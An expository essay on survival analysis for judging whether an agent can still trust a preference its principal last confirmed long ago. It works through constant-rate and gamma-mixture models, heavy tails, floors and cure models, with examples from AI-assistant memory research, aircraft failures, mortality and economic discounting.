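# Uncertainty about how fast preferences change, and how far to trust a long-unchanged preference

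## A preference last confirmed some time ago, and the constant-rate model

An agent who acts for someone else often has to rely on a wish that person expressed some time ago. This is true of trustees, people who hold a power of attorney, and software assistants that keep notes about their users. The wish may have changed since, and sometimes the agent cannot ask. How far to trust it depends on how fast wishes of that sort change, which the agent usually knows only roughly. Most of the tools for this problem come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The main question is whether a preference deserves more trust because it has stayed the same for a long time.

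Suppose a woman asks an agent to manage her affairs while she lives somewhere no message can reach. She is the *principal*, the person for whom the agent acts and whose wishes it must estimate. Her standing instruction is to give a tenth of her income each year to a particular hospital. She last confirmed it five years ago, and this year's gift is due next week. Instructions of this kind change on average at a rate of 0.2 a year, or about once every five years.

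Language models tend to rely too heavily on the old instruction. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, wrote 4,245 five-option questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation history. Some users' preferences changed after a life event, and these users mentioned the event but didn't state the new preference. One user, for example, liked Socratic discussion, then became a chief executive and wanted direct frameworks. If the user had voiced the earlier preference, it was one of the four wrong answers, so a model with evenly spread errors would pick it in 25% of its mistakes. All 25 models picked it more often, and the most accurate of them, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points, so those models were much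 better at using a stated preference than at working out that the old one had lapsed.

### Switches and drifts

The principal could change her mind in two ways. She might suddenly replace one preference with another (a *switch*), for example by deciding that the money should go to a school instead. Or the strength or target of her preference might change gradually (*drift*), for example if her attachment to the hospital faded over the years until she would rather give a twentieth of her income than a tenth.

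People's behaviour shows both gradual and abrupt change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained trajectories of interest, taken from about a million real engagement events, and finds that some fade slowly while others spike. A spike is hard to interpret because it may come from a passing need, curiosity about the news, or the start of a lasting interest. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a study of memory in personal assistants, uses separate test episodes for abrupt and gradual change for much the same reason.

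Switches are easier to handle mathematically than drift, because at any moment a switch either has happened or has not. Li and colleagues model their simulated users with switches, so each preference stays constant until a life event replaces it. A drifting preference is harder to model because it is always slightly different from what it was. A threshold partly solves this problem. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026), a study of how long stored facts stay current, counts a value as replaced only when a new one differs from it by a meaningful amount. For example, a blood pressure reading of 145/95 replaces an earlier 120/80, but a second reading of 120/80 does not. The agent could likewise count the instruction as changed once the principal's preferred gift has moved by, say, a fifth. But this discards information about how far the preference has moved, so drift eventually needs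 its own mathematics.

### From a rate of change to a survival curve

The *survival curve*, S(t), is the probability that a preference is still unchanged after time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The *rate of change*, which statisticians call the hazard rate and write λ, is the chance per unit of time that a preference changes, given that it has not changed yet.

The condition at the end of that definition matters. With 1,000 instructions and a rate of 0.2 a year, about 17 change in the first month (1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 12). By the end of the year 181 have changed, not 200, because each month's changes come from a smaller pool than the last.

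The same reasoning gives the whole curve, even for a rate that varies over time. Cut time into short slices of length d. An instruction that has lasted until time x gets through the next slice with probability of about 1 − λ(x)d. To be unchanged at time t it has to get through every slice, so S(t) is the product of all these terms. Now take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. When d is small, the logarithm of 1 − λ(x)d is very nearly −λ(x)d, so the logarithm of S(t) is minus the sum of all the λ(x)d. As the slices shrink, that sum becomes the area under the rate from 0 to t:

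S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx

Λ(t) is the accumulated rate. In his Princeton lecture notes *Survival Models*, Rodríguez derives the same formula by noting that the rate equals minus the slope of log S(t) and integrating from S(0) = 1. He suggests thinking of Λ(t) as the sum of the risks faced up to time t.

Survival up to time t depends only on that sum. Suppose the rate is 0.6 in an instruction's first year and 0.1 in each of the next four. The accumulated rate after five years is 1.0, the same as for a steady rate of 0.2 a year, so in both cases 37% of instructions last five years. But in the sixth year the rate is 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An agent who knows only that 37% of instructions last five years therefore cannot tell whether a five-year-old instruction is safer than a new one.

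### The constant-rate model

If the rate never varies, the area under it is a rectangle of height λ and width t, and the formula becomes

S(t) = exp(−λt)

This is the constant-rate model, and the curve is exponential. The average time until a change is 1/λ, which is five years for the principal's instruction. The *half-life* is the time after which half of all such preferences have changed. Setting exp(−λt) equal to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 3.5 years here. It is shorter than the average because a minority of very durable instructions pull the average up.

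| Years since last confirmation | Accumulated rate | Probability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.8% |

After five years, the chance that the principal has never changed her mind is 37%. The chance that her instruction matches her present wishes is a little higher, because she might have switched to the school and then back. The 37% excludes that case because a survival curve shows only the time to the first change.

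The rate would be constant in one plausible case. Suppose that events serious enough to make the principal reconsider (a move, a bereavement, a quarrel with the hospital) arrive at random, at a steady average of two a year, and that each has a one in ten chance of overturning the instruction. The time until one does so then follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year. The proof is in Random's *The Exponential Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability text. Engineers use a similar argument. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's reliability handbook, gives the example of a component that fails when a cosmic-ray particle arrives. Because the particles arrive at a constant rate, the component's lifetime is exponential. The handbook also recommends the model for the long middle stretch of a machine's life, after early defects have appeared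 and before wear sets in.

Rodríguez is less keen, calling the exponential "probably too simple to be useful in applications in its own right". Whether it suits preferences depends on whether the events that disturb them keep coming at the same pace and with the same force. A donor who has already stuck with the hospital through two quarrels may be harder to move by a third, though this would need to be checked against data.

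### Ten unchanged years and the eleventh

The constant-rate model has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose an instruction has already stood for s years. The probability that it stands for another t years is S(s + t) divided by S(s), by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. With a constant rate this is

exp(−λ(s + t)) ÷ exp(−λs) = exp(−λt)

If instructions change at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, 13.5% last ten years and 11.1% last eleven, so a ten-year-old instruction has an 82% chance of lasting another year. A new instruction has the same 82% chance of lasting its first year. This property, called *memorylessness*, means that how long an instruction has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last.

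No other curve has this property. If past survival makes no difference, then S(s + t) must equal S(s) × S(t) for every s and t. Survival over n years is then S(1) to the power n, survival over half a year is the square root of S(1), and so on for every fraction. Because the curve is continuous, these values determine it everywhere, and it must be an exponential with a constant rate.

So anyone who thinks that ten unchanged years make an eleventh more likely has to give up some part of the model. One option is to say that a preference's own rate of change falls as the preference ages. Another is to keep the rate constant but treat it as unknown. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) discusses the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer expected futures, and places the exponential distribution exactly on the border where that tendency disappears. The standard example is a radioactive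 atom with a known half-life, whose prospects stay the same however long it has lasted.

### The observed record and the absence

Calling a preference "old" conflates two lengths of time. The *observed record*, T, is how long the agent saw the preference stay the same. The *absence*, t, is the time since the last confirmation, during which the agent observed nothing. Suppose the agent worked alongside the principal for ten years, often heard her repeat the instruction, and last saw her when she left five years ago. Then T is 10 and t is 5.

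Only the ten years are evidence of stability. During the other five she could have switched on any day and the agent's file would look the same as it does now. This is easy to overlook when the preference is stored in a database. The memory design in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) therefore attaches two kinds of date to each fact: the interval during which the fact counts as active in the store, and the time of the last observation. An entry stays active until a newer one replaces it, so if nobody is in touch with the user, it can stay active indefinitely, whatever has happened in the user's life. Li and colleagues build the same gap into their simulated histories. If a user last expresses a preference on day 10 and a life event changes it on day 45, the absence still runs from day 10, because the event did not reveal the new preference.

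A fresh confirmation changes both numbers. Karhade calls a repeat observation of the same value a reinforcement, and it restarts the clock. If the principal wrote tomorrow to say that the hospital should still have the money, t would drop to zero and T would grow to fifteen years. (Strictly, the last five of those would be weaker evidence than the first ten, because she might have switched and switched back while nobody was looking.)

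In the constant-rate model with a known rate, the agent's confidence does not depend on T. After a five-year absence, it is exp(−0.2 × 5), or 37%, whether the instruction had stood for one year or ten before the principal left.

### Where the rate comes from

Designers of memory for AI assistants already use this formula, and each has had to choose a value for λ. In *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running language-model agents over long periods, confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default. Hossain and colleagues multiply confidence by exp(−γ × time since last corroboration), with γ set at 0.01 a day for stable values (a half-life of about 69 days), 0.1 for preferences tied to a project or setting (about 7 days), and 0.5 for passing goals (about 1.4 days). They chose these rates by trial on validation data. When they let the system learn the rates along with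 everything else, the rates collapsed towards a single value and the system followed fewer genuine changes of preference.

The shortest half-life for ordinary preferences comes from *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026), which sorts facts about a user into eleven categories. It gives identity a half-life of 19 days, preferences and habits 6 days, and logistical details 4 days. A 6-day half-life means about 42 changes a year, some 200 times the rate for the principal's instruction. The researchers chose these rates by hand to help rank which facts the assistant retrieves, within limits that the ranking had to satisfy, so the rates don't measure how fast people change. In ten of the eleven categories, multiplying the rate by anything from a quarter to four barely altered what the system retrieved. A rate that is wrong by a large factor can evidently still work well for ranking, at least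 over weeks. An agent deciding whether to send a tenth of someone's income to a hospital after five years has much less room for error, because its confidence would be 61% at half the assumed rate and 14% at double.

Reasoning about an unknown rate starts with a *prior*, the probability distribution an observer assigns to something unknown before seeing a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule then reweights each possibility by how probable it made that evidence, which gives the *posterior*. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's belief about its user's current preferences this way, updated after each new interaction. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) applies the same kind of updating to beliefs about λ.

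The other idea is the *heavy tail*, which matters because uncertainty about λ can produce one. A survival curve has a heavy tail if it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, however low its rate. One example is 1/(1 + t), with t in years. It falls to 50% after one year and 9% after ten, below the exponential's 13.5% in the table. It then takes another 11 years to halve, while the exponential keeps halving every 3.5 years, so the two cross during the fourteenth year. At thirty years the heavy-tailed curve is at 3.2% and the exponential at 0.25%, so the choice between them matters a great deal for very old preferences.

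The agent's figure of 0.2 a year is an average over many people's instructions. This principal may reconsider her giving every spring, or she may have settled on the hospital at thirty and hardly thought about it since. The constant-rate model, as used so far, treats the average as her own rate, λ, even though that rate is unknown.

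## Averaging over an unknown rate of change

An agent that doesn't know the principal's own rate can list the rates she might have, work out the survival curve for each, and average the curves. Although each curve is exponential, their average is not, and it falls more slowly than an exponential with the average rate.

Suppose there are only two kinds of principal. Settled principals change half of their remaining instructions every ten years, and restless principals change half of theirs every two years. These are constant rates of about 0.07 and 0.35 a year, with an average of 0.21, close to the 0.2 used so far. The arithmetic is easier in halvings, where the rates are 0.1 a year for the settled group and 0.5 for the restless group, with an average of 0.3. The example starts with 64 instructions, 32 from each group.

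| Years | Settled, unchanged | Restless, unchanged | Total unchanged | Total if all 64 had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

An agent that used the average rate would expect 8 instructions to last ten years, but 17 do. Its estimate for twenty years would be wrong by a factor of eight.

The error comes from ignoring whose instructions remain unchanged. Half of the new instructions belong to restless principals, but only one in 17 of the ten-year-old ones does. The average rate of change therefore falls from 0.21 a year for new instructions to (16 × 0.07 + 1 × 0.35) ÷ 17, or about 0.09 a year, for ten-year-old ones, even though no principal has become more settled.

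The same arithmetic works for a single principal. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be settled or restless, the chance that her instruction is unchanged after ten years is 17 in 64, or 27%.

### The effective rate and why it falls

Now let λ have any spread of possible values, and write E[ ] for the average over that spread. The averaged survival curve is

S(t) = E[exp(−λt)]

The rate of change is again minus the slope of log S(t), or −S′(t) ÷ S(t). Differentiating exp(−λt) with respect to t brings down a factor of −λ. The *effective rate*, the rate that the averaged curve implies, is therefore

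h(t) = E[λ exp(−λt)] ÷ E[exp(−λt)]

This is a weighted average of the possible rates, where the weight on each rate is exp(−λt), the chance that a preference with that rate has lasted until t. At the start all the weights equal 1, so h(0) is the ordinary mean. Later the high rates lose weight fastest. After ten years the weights in the two-group example are 1/2 and 1/32, the 16 to 1 ratio in the table. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, warn against using the ordinary mean at later times because a rate is conditional on survival, so its average has to be too.

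How fast does h(t) fall? Give the averages short names:

A = E[exp(−λt)], B = E[λ exp(−λt)], C = E[λ² exp(−λt)]

Then h = B/A. Differentiating with respect to t gives A′ = −B and B′ = −C, and the quotient rule gives

h′(t) = (B′A − BA′) ÷ A² = (−CA + B²) ÷ A² = −[C/A − (B/A)²]

B/A is the mean of λ among preferences that are still unchanged at t, and C/A is the mean of λ² among the same preferences. The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, so

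h′(t) = −Var(λ given no change by t)

A variance is never negative, so the effective rate never rises, and it falls for as long as any uncertainty about λ remains, even though every possible λ is constant. In the two-group example, the rates start about 0.14 either side of their mean, so the variance is about 0.019 and the effective annual rate at first falls by about 0.019 each year. By the tenth year the variance is down to 0.004 and the fall has slowed, because few restless principals are left to drop out.

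*Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (Lesniewski, 2026) proves this identity for pools of mortgages. Borrowers who are quick to refinance leave a pool early, so the rate of early repayment falls as the pool ages, even if the incentive to refinance stays the same. The identity shows that differences between borrowers are enough to cause this fall, even if no borrower loses interest in refinancing.

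Lesniewski also covers rates that change over time. The slope of the effective rate is then the average slope of the individual rates minus the variance of those rates. If every principal's rate in the two-group example rose by 0.01 a year, the effective rate would still fall at first, by about 0.009 a year. The effective rate can therefore fall even while individual preferences are becoming less stable.

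How the effective rate falls later on depends on the shape of the spread. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (2023), which studies how infection removes the most exposed people first, extends the identity to higher derivatives. The second derivative depends on how lopsided the spread is. If most preferences have low rates and a few have very high ones, the effective rate drops steeply at first and then levels out, because the few very changeable preferences change early.

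### Averaging the rates first

A tempting shortcut is to average the possible rates and put the result into exp(−λt). For any given mean rate, this understates survival.

Suppose the mean rate is 0.2 a year and the absence lasts ten years. If the rate is exactly 0.2, survival is 13.5%. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, average survival is 51%. The errors in the rate don't cancel out because a rate of 0 raises survival by 86.5 points, to 100%, while a rate of 0.4 lowers it by only 11.7 points, to 1.8%.

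The general result is Jensen's inequality. Plotted against λ, exp(−λt) is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above the curve. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average:

E[exp(−λt)] ≥ exp(−E[λ]t)

After any absence longer than zero, the two sides are equal only if λ is certain.

For short absences the gap is small, roughly half the variance of λ times t² as a proportion of survival. If the standard deviation of λ is 0.2 a year, the shortcut understates survival by about 2% after one year. But the gap grows at first with the square of the absence's length, and for long absences the shortcut is badly wrong.

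### The gamma distribution

Two rates are too few to describe what an agent might believe about a person. A common choice for a full spread of rates is the gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and keeps the algebra short. Its density is

f(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) exp(−βλ) ÷ Γ(α)

Here α is the shape, β is the rate parameter (measured in years), and Γ(α) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is α/β and the variance is α/β².

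To find S(t), multiply the density by exp(−λt) and integrate over λ. The multiplication turns exp(−βλ) into exp(−(β + t)λ) and leaves everything else alone. The result would be a gamma density with β + t in place of β, except that it starts with β^α where such a density would have (β + t)^α. The integral is the ratio of the two:

S(t) = (β ÷ (β + t))^α

Taking minus the slope of the logarithm gives the effective rate:

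h(t) = α ÷ (β + t)

Among preferences unchanged at t, the rates again follow a gamma distribution, with the same α but β + t in place of β. Its variance is α/(β + t)². The slope of its mean, α/(β + t), is the negative of this variance, which agrees with the variance identity.

In *Bayesians Learn While Waiting*, Jewell (1978) derived the same survival curve from a gamma prior on an unknown failure rate, while studying how long equipment and insured lives last. Jewell calls the curve a shifted Pareto distribution. The Pareto is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, and S(t) eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^α.

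If α = 1 and β = 5 years for the principal's instruction, the mean rate is 0.2 a year, as before, and S(t) = 5/(5 + t).

| Years since last confirmation | Unchanged, rate known to be 0.2 | Unchanged, rate unknown with mean 0.2 | Effective rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 37% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 14% | 33% | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 9% | 0.02 |

After the principal's five-year absence, the agent's confidence that she has never changed her mind is 50% if it averages over the unknown rate of change, compared with 37% if it treats the rate as known. At fifty years, the averaged confidence is 2,000 times as high as the known-rate confidence. Confidence halves every 3.5 years when the rate is known, but with averaging the first halving takes five years, the second takes another ten, and the third another twenty.

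The 9% figure for fifty years depends almost entirely on how much probability the agent put on very low rates, where it has the least evidence. This spread of rates gives an 18% chance that the principal's rate is below 0.04 a year, low enough for an instruction to last 25 years or more on average. Among instructions that do last fifty years, 89% have rates that low. A different spread with the same mean could give a much smaller figure than 9%.

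The effect of uncertainty also depends on what the agent's figure of 0.2 measures. The table keeps the mean rate at 0.2, which is right if the figure comes from how often new instructions change. Suppose instead that someone tracked a group of instructions and found that 37% lasted five years. That finding fits a constant rate of 0.2, but it also fits a gamma spread with α = 1 and β = 2.9 years, whose mean rate is 0.34. Survival under the gamma spread is lower after one year (74%, against 82% for the constant rate) and higher after ten (23%, against 14%). The curves cross at five years, where both must match the measurement. In this case, uncertainty about the rate makes an instruction less trustworthy than the constant-rate model implies during its first five years, and more trustworthy after that.

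### One unknown rate, or many different rates

The average in S(t) can be read in two ways. In the first, the principal has a single fixed rate, and the spread of rates describes one observer's uncertainty about it. In the second, there is a large population of principals whose rates differ, and the spread describes how common each rate is. Ord gives both readings for lifetimes in general. Of the first, he writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." In the second, the population changes as its least durable members drop out.

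Both readings give the same curve, and Jewell shows that this remains true after time has passed. Among all the items in a mixed population that have survived to some age, a certain fraction will last a further ten years. A single item of unknown quality has exactly that chance of lasting a further ten years, once the prior is updated on its survival to the same age. Jewell calls this result "surprising, but satisfying".

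The readings give different results when an agent, or the company that runs it, acts for many people. Suppose it holds instructions from 100 principals who have all been out of reach for five years, with α = 1 and β = 5 as before. If each principal has a different rate, about 50 of the instructions will be unchanged, and usually between 40 and 60. If all the principals share one unknown rate, the expected number is still 50, but the fraction unchanged is exp(−5λ), which under this spread of rates is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The company could find that nearly all its instructions had lapsed. It could also learn a lot by contacting a few of the principals because, as Jewell points out, items that share a rate carry information about one another. If the principals had separate rates drawn from a known spread, the company would learn nothing about the rest by contacting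 one.

Under either reading, h(t) is the rate for a preference that has lasted until t. While the principal is absent, the agent has no evidence that the preference has lasted, so its beliefs about the principal's rate are the same in the fifth year as on the first day. The agent can calculate S(t) without new evidence, because the average already reflects that most long survivals come from low rates.

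### Air conditioners, mortality and light bulbs

The best-known data on this effect are the flying hours between failures of the air conditioning on Boeing 720 jets, which the statistician Frank Proschan studied in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963). Engineers often found failure rates that seemed to fall with time, which was puzzling because machines wear out. Proschan suspected that the cause was unnoticed differences between machines.

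Lindqvist (2005) prints part of the data in *Lecture Week 10 Supplement*. There were 13 planes, which count as 17 systems because major overhauls split some of the records. The average time between failures varies widely. Plane 7908 averaged 142 hours between failures before its overhaul and 35 hours after it. Plane 7909 averaged 71 hours before and 143 after. Some of these averages come from only five or ten intervals, so part of the variation is chance.

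*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) sets out Proschan's argument. Proschan first tested each system for a trend, combined the results, and found no significant sign that failures were becoming more or less frequent. A similar test supported an exponential distribution for each plane, "although to each plane may correspond a different failure rate". He then pooled the intervals from all the planes and applied a test that is sensitive to a falling rate. If every plane had shared one exponential distribution, a result that extreme would have had a probability of 0.007. His earlier work with Barlow and Marshall had shown that a mixture of exponential distributions has a falling failure rate, so differences between planes could account for the pooled pattern without any air conditioner improving.

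Later analyses mostly support Proschan. Lindqvist fitted a model that allows for differences between systems, a trend over each system's life and non-exponential intervals between failures. The intervals were consistent with an exponential distribution, and the systems clearly differed. But there was a slight trend towards more frequent failures as each system aged (p = 0.022).

Individual planes are harder to judge. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) fits an exponential distribution to plane 7912's 30 intervals between failures and finds a good fit (p = 0.56). *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plots the same plane's failures in order and finds that they become more frequent over time, while those of plane 7913 become less frequent. The findings are compatible because the test of fit ignores the order of the intervals.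 For plane 7913, however, Lindqvist saw no significant departure from a steady rate in the same kind of plot. With about 30 failures per plane, it is hard to tell a weak trend from chance.

The principal's example assumes much more variation in rates than the aircraft data show. Lindqvist estimates that the variance of the air conditioners' rates is about 0.11 when their mean is scaled to 1, so the standard deviation is about a third of the mean. In the principal's example, where α = 1, the standard deviation equals the mean. Averaging over rates has a large effect only when the rates differ a lot. If principals differed only as much as the air conditioners did, an instruction would have a 16% chance of lasting ten years, much closer to the 14% for a constant rate than to the 33% for α = 1.

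Proschan could compare rates between planes because each plane failed many times. People die only once, so demographers have to assume a spread of individual risk. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard did this in *The Impact of Heterogeneity in Individual Frailty on the Dynamics of Mortality* (1979), where *frailty* is an unobserved number for how high a person's risk of death is compared with other people's. An adult's risk rises steeply with age, but the measured death rate rises more slowly among the very old. Finkelstein and Esaulova explain that a gamma distribution of frailty would produce this slowdown, because the frailest people die first and leave a hardier group behind. They also report an experiment with a mixed batch of miniature light bulbs, in which the failure rate rose and then fell.

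Death rates fall during childhood. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) reproduces this decline exactly with a model in which each child's risk stays constant but risks differ between children. The paper adds that survival figures for a whole population cannot distinguish this from a real fall in each child's risk. A falling rate of change among preferences could have either explanation.

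### Discounting the future

Economists arrived at the same formulas by asking how much a future payment is worth today. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar due in t years is worth exp(−rt) now, which has the same form as the constant-rate survival curve.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers how to value projects whose benefits arrive over centuries, such as limiting climate change, when future interest rates are unknown. He argues that planners should average the discount factors, exp(−rt), rather than the rates. Suppose rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely. At their mean of 4%, a dollar due in a hundred years is worth 1.8 cents today. Averaging the discount factors makes it worth 18 cents, almost all of it from the 1% case. By then the effective rate has fallen to 1.01%, and Weitzman proves that it always approaches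 the lowest possible rate. The paper also contains the variance identity, with interest rates in place of rates of change.

The biologist Peter Sozou's *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) is closer to the principal's case, because it concerns something that may disappear. As Said explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a promised reward with a 60% chance of still being available when it falls due is worth 60% of its full value today, so its survival curve is also its discount curve. Sozou assumed that the reward faces a constant but unknown risk of vanishing, and gave that risk an exponential prior, which is a gamma distribution with α = 1. The resulting discount curve is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the mean risk. With k = 0.2 a year, this is exactly the averaged curve for the principal's instruction. Psychologists call this shape hyperbolic discounting, and many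 have treated it as a sign of inconsistency, because people who discount this way seem certain to abandon their own plans.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy 2005) explains why someone whose discount rate falls with delay need not reverse her choices as time passes. Suppose a woman can have $100 now or $110 in a year, and her confidence that a promise will last t years is 5/(5 + t). The later payment is worth 110 × 5/6, or about $92, so she takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven, the values are $33.33 and $34.38, and she prefers to wait. She will still prefer to wait in ten years' time, when the $100 is available at once, if the promise is still good. By then she will have learned that its risk of vanishing is probably low. The chance that it lasts one more year will be 15/16, which makes the $110 worth about $103.

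Interest rates are different, because the passing of ten years does not by itself make low rates more likely. A planner who still used the original spread of rates after ten years would discount the next year as heavily as the first, and might abandon the plan. Halevy credits the economist Omar Azfar with noticing that Weitzman's framework leads to such inconsistent choices.

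## How the assumed spread of rates sets the long-run curve

The longer the principal is away, the more the agent's confidence depends on the spread of rates it has assumed. After a very long absence, that confidence depends almost entirely on how much probability the agent has placed on rates near zero.

### The rule for rates near zero

A preference whose rate is well above 1/t has little chance of lasting until t. At fifty years, 1/t is 0.02 a year. A preference with a rate of 0.2 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long, while one with a rate of 0.01 has a 61% chance. Only rates up to a few times 1/t contribute much to the average, and this range shrinks toward zero as t grows.

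To turn this into a formula, suppose that the density f(λ) is close to cλ^(α−1) when λ is small, where c and α are positive constants. If α = 1, the density is flat near zero. If α is larger, the density falls to zero and very low rates are rare. If α is below 1, the density rises without limit and very low rates are common. The averaged curve is

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ f(λ) exp(−λt) dλ

Now measure each rate in units of 1/t by writing λ = x/t:

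S(t) = (1/t) ∫₀^∞ f(x/t) exp(−x) dx

The factor exp(−x) makes large values of x negligible. For the rest, x/t is close to zero once t is large, so f(x/t) is close to c(x/t)^(α−1). The powers of t come out of the integral, and what remains inside is Γ(α), the constant from the gamma density:

S(t) ≈ c Γ(α) ÷ t^α

If the density of rates behaves like λ^(α−1) near zero, the curve's tail falls like t^(−α). Touchette and Beck, in *Asymptotics of superstatistics*, derive the same rule for physical systems whose temperature varies from place to place, and stress that the rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent.

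The rule also works in reverse. Karamata's theorem, which *Universal tail profile of Gaussian multiplicative chaos* (2019) states in full, implies that the survival curve falls in proportion to t^(−α) if and only if the probability of a rate below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^α. An agent that adopts a curve with a 1/t tail has therefore, perhaps without noticing, made an assumption about how common very low rates are.

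Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that the effective rate approaches α/t, so in the long run it does not depend even on the constant c. Demographers use the same mathematics for deaths at extreme ages, where individual risks rise steeply. Steinsaltz and Wachter (2006), in *Understanding Mortality Rate Deceleration and Heterogeneity*, show that a population's death rate levels off precisely when the distribution of frailty follows a power of this kind near zero.

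### Uniform and gamma spreads

Ord works through the case in which λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. The density is 1/K throughout, so

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ exp(−λt) dλ = (1 − exp(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible, so confidence is about 1/(Kt), which matches the rule for α = 1. If K is 0.4 a year, which gives the familiar mean of 0.2, confidence is 1/20, or 5%, after an absence of fifty years and half that after a hundred.

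This uniform spread stops at 0.4, while the gamma distribution with α = 1 and β = 5 allows rates of any size. They share little except a positive density at zero, yet their effective rates at fifty years are 0.020 and 0.018 a year, both close to 1/50.

For gamma spreads with a mean of 0.2 a year, confidence after fifty years is 22% for α = 1/2, 9% for α = 1, 0.7% for α = 4 and 0.03% for α = 20. The chance of a rate below 0.02 a year is a quarter for α = 1/2 but less than one in a thousand for α = 4.

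The power law is a good approximation only once t is much larger than β, which can take a long time. For α = 4 and β = 20 years, it gives 2.6% at fifty years, nearly four times the exact figure, so an agent with an exact formula should use that instead.

Some densities vanish near zero faster than any power of λ. In Touchette and Beck's example, the density behaves like exp(−c/λ), and the tail falls roughly like exp(−2√(ct)), which is faster than any power of t but slower than any exponential. Any spread that reaches down to zero produces a heavy tail, because for any small rate ε, S(t) is at least the probability of a rate below ε, times exp(−εt). We can choose ε below the rate of any given exponential, so the averaged curve eventually lies above that exponential.

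### A floor under every rate

The heavy tail disappears if no rate can be below some minimum. Suppose that even the most settled principal faces a background risk of 0.05 a year of changing her mind, and that each principal has an extra rate μ on top. Her chance of lasting until t is exp(−0.05t) × exp(−μt). The first factor is the same for everyone, so it comes outside the average. If μ has an exponential distribution with mean 0.15, then

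S(t) = exp(−0.05t) ÷ (1 + 0.15t)

Engineers add up risks in the same way. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives in data centres, explains that when several independent causes can each make a drive fail, their rates add and their survival curves multiply. The study can only assume that the causes are independent, because its data show one failure per drive and never the cause.

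With a floor of 0.05 a year, the effective rate falls from 0.2 a year to 0.11 after ten years and 0.068 after fifty, but never goes below the floor. Weitzman's result about the lowest possible interest rate describes the same behavior. Finkelstein and Esaulova add that the rate approaches the floor however the probability is distributed just above it. Ord points out that the Lindy effect then fades. A very old instruction is therefore hardly safer to rely on than an old one.

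A floor on the rate of change makes little difference until the absence is comparable to 1 divided by the floor, which is twenty years for a floor of 0.05 per year. That floor multiplies confidence by 0.95 after one year, 0.61 after ten and 0.08 after fifty.

### Preferences that never change

The opposite case is a share p of preferences that never change at all. If S_u(t) is the survival curve of the others,

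S(t) = p + (1 − p) S_u(t)

and the curve levels off at p. This is the limiting case α = 0 of the near-zero rule. Medical statisticians call it a cure model, because they use it for treatments after which some patients never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, trace such models back to the 1940s.

If a fifth of instructions never change and the rest change at a rate of 0.25 a year, 27% are unchanged after ten years, and three quarters of those will never change. Ord notes in a footnote that, more generally, when something has a chance of lasting forever, that chance rises the longer it has already lasted.

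The fifth of instructions that the model treats as never changing may instead change very slowly. When the event is death, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues similarly interpret the cured share as the patients whose risk becomes negligible after a long enough time. If that fifth changed at 0.005 a year, 16% of all instructions would last fifty years, rather than 20%, and the curve would slope gently where the model makes it flat.

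### Six spreads with the same mean

The table compares six spreads, each with a mean rate of 0.2 a year. The last four columns give the chance that an instruction is still unchanged.

| Spread of rates | Chance of a rate below 0.02 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.2 | 0 | 82% | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| Gamma, α = 1, β = 5 | 9.5% | 83% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
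| Gamma, α = 4, β = 20 | 0.08% | 82% | 41% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.4 | 5% | 82% | 43% | 25% | 5% |
| Floor of 0.05 plus an exponential part with mean 0.15 | 0 | 83% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| One fifth immovable, the rest at 0.25 | 20% | 82% | 43% | 27% | 20% |

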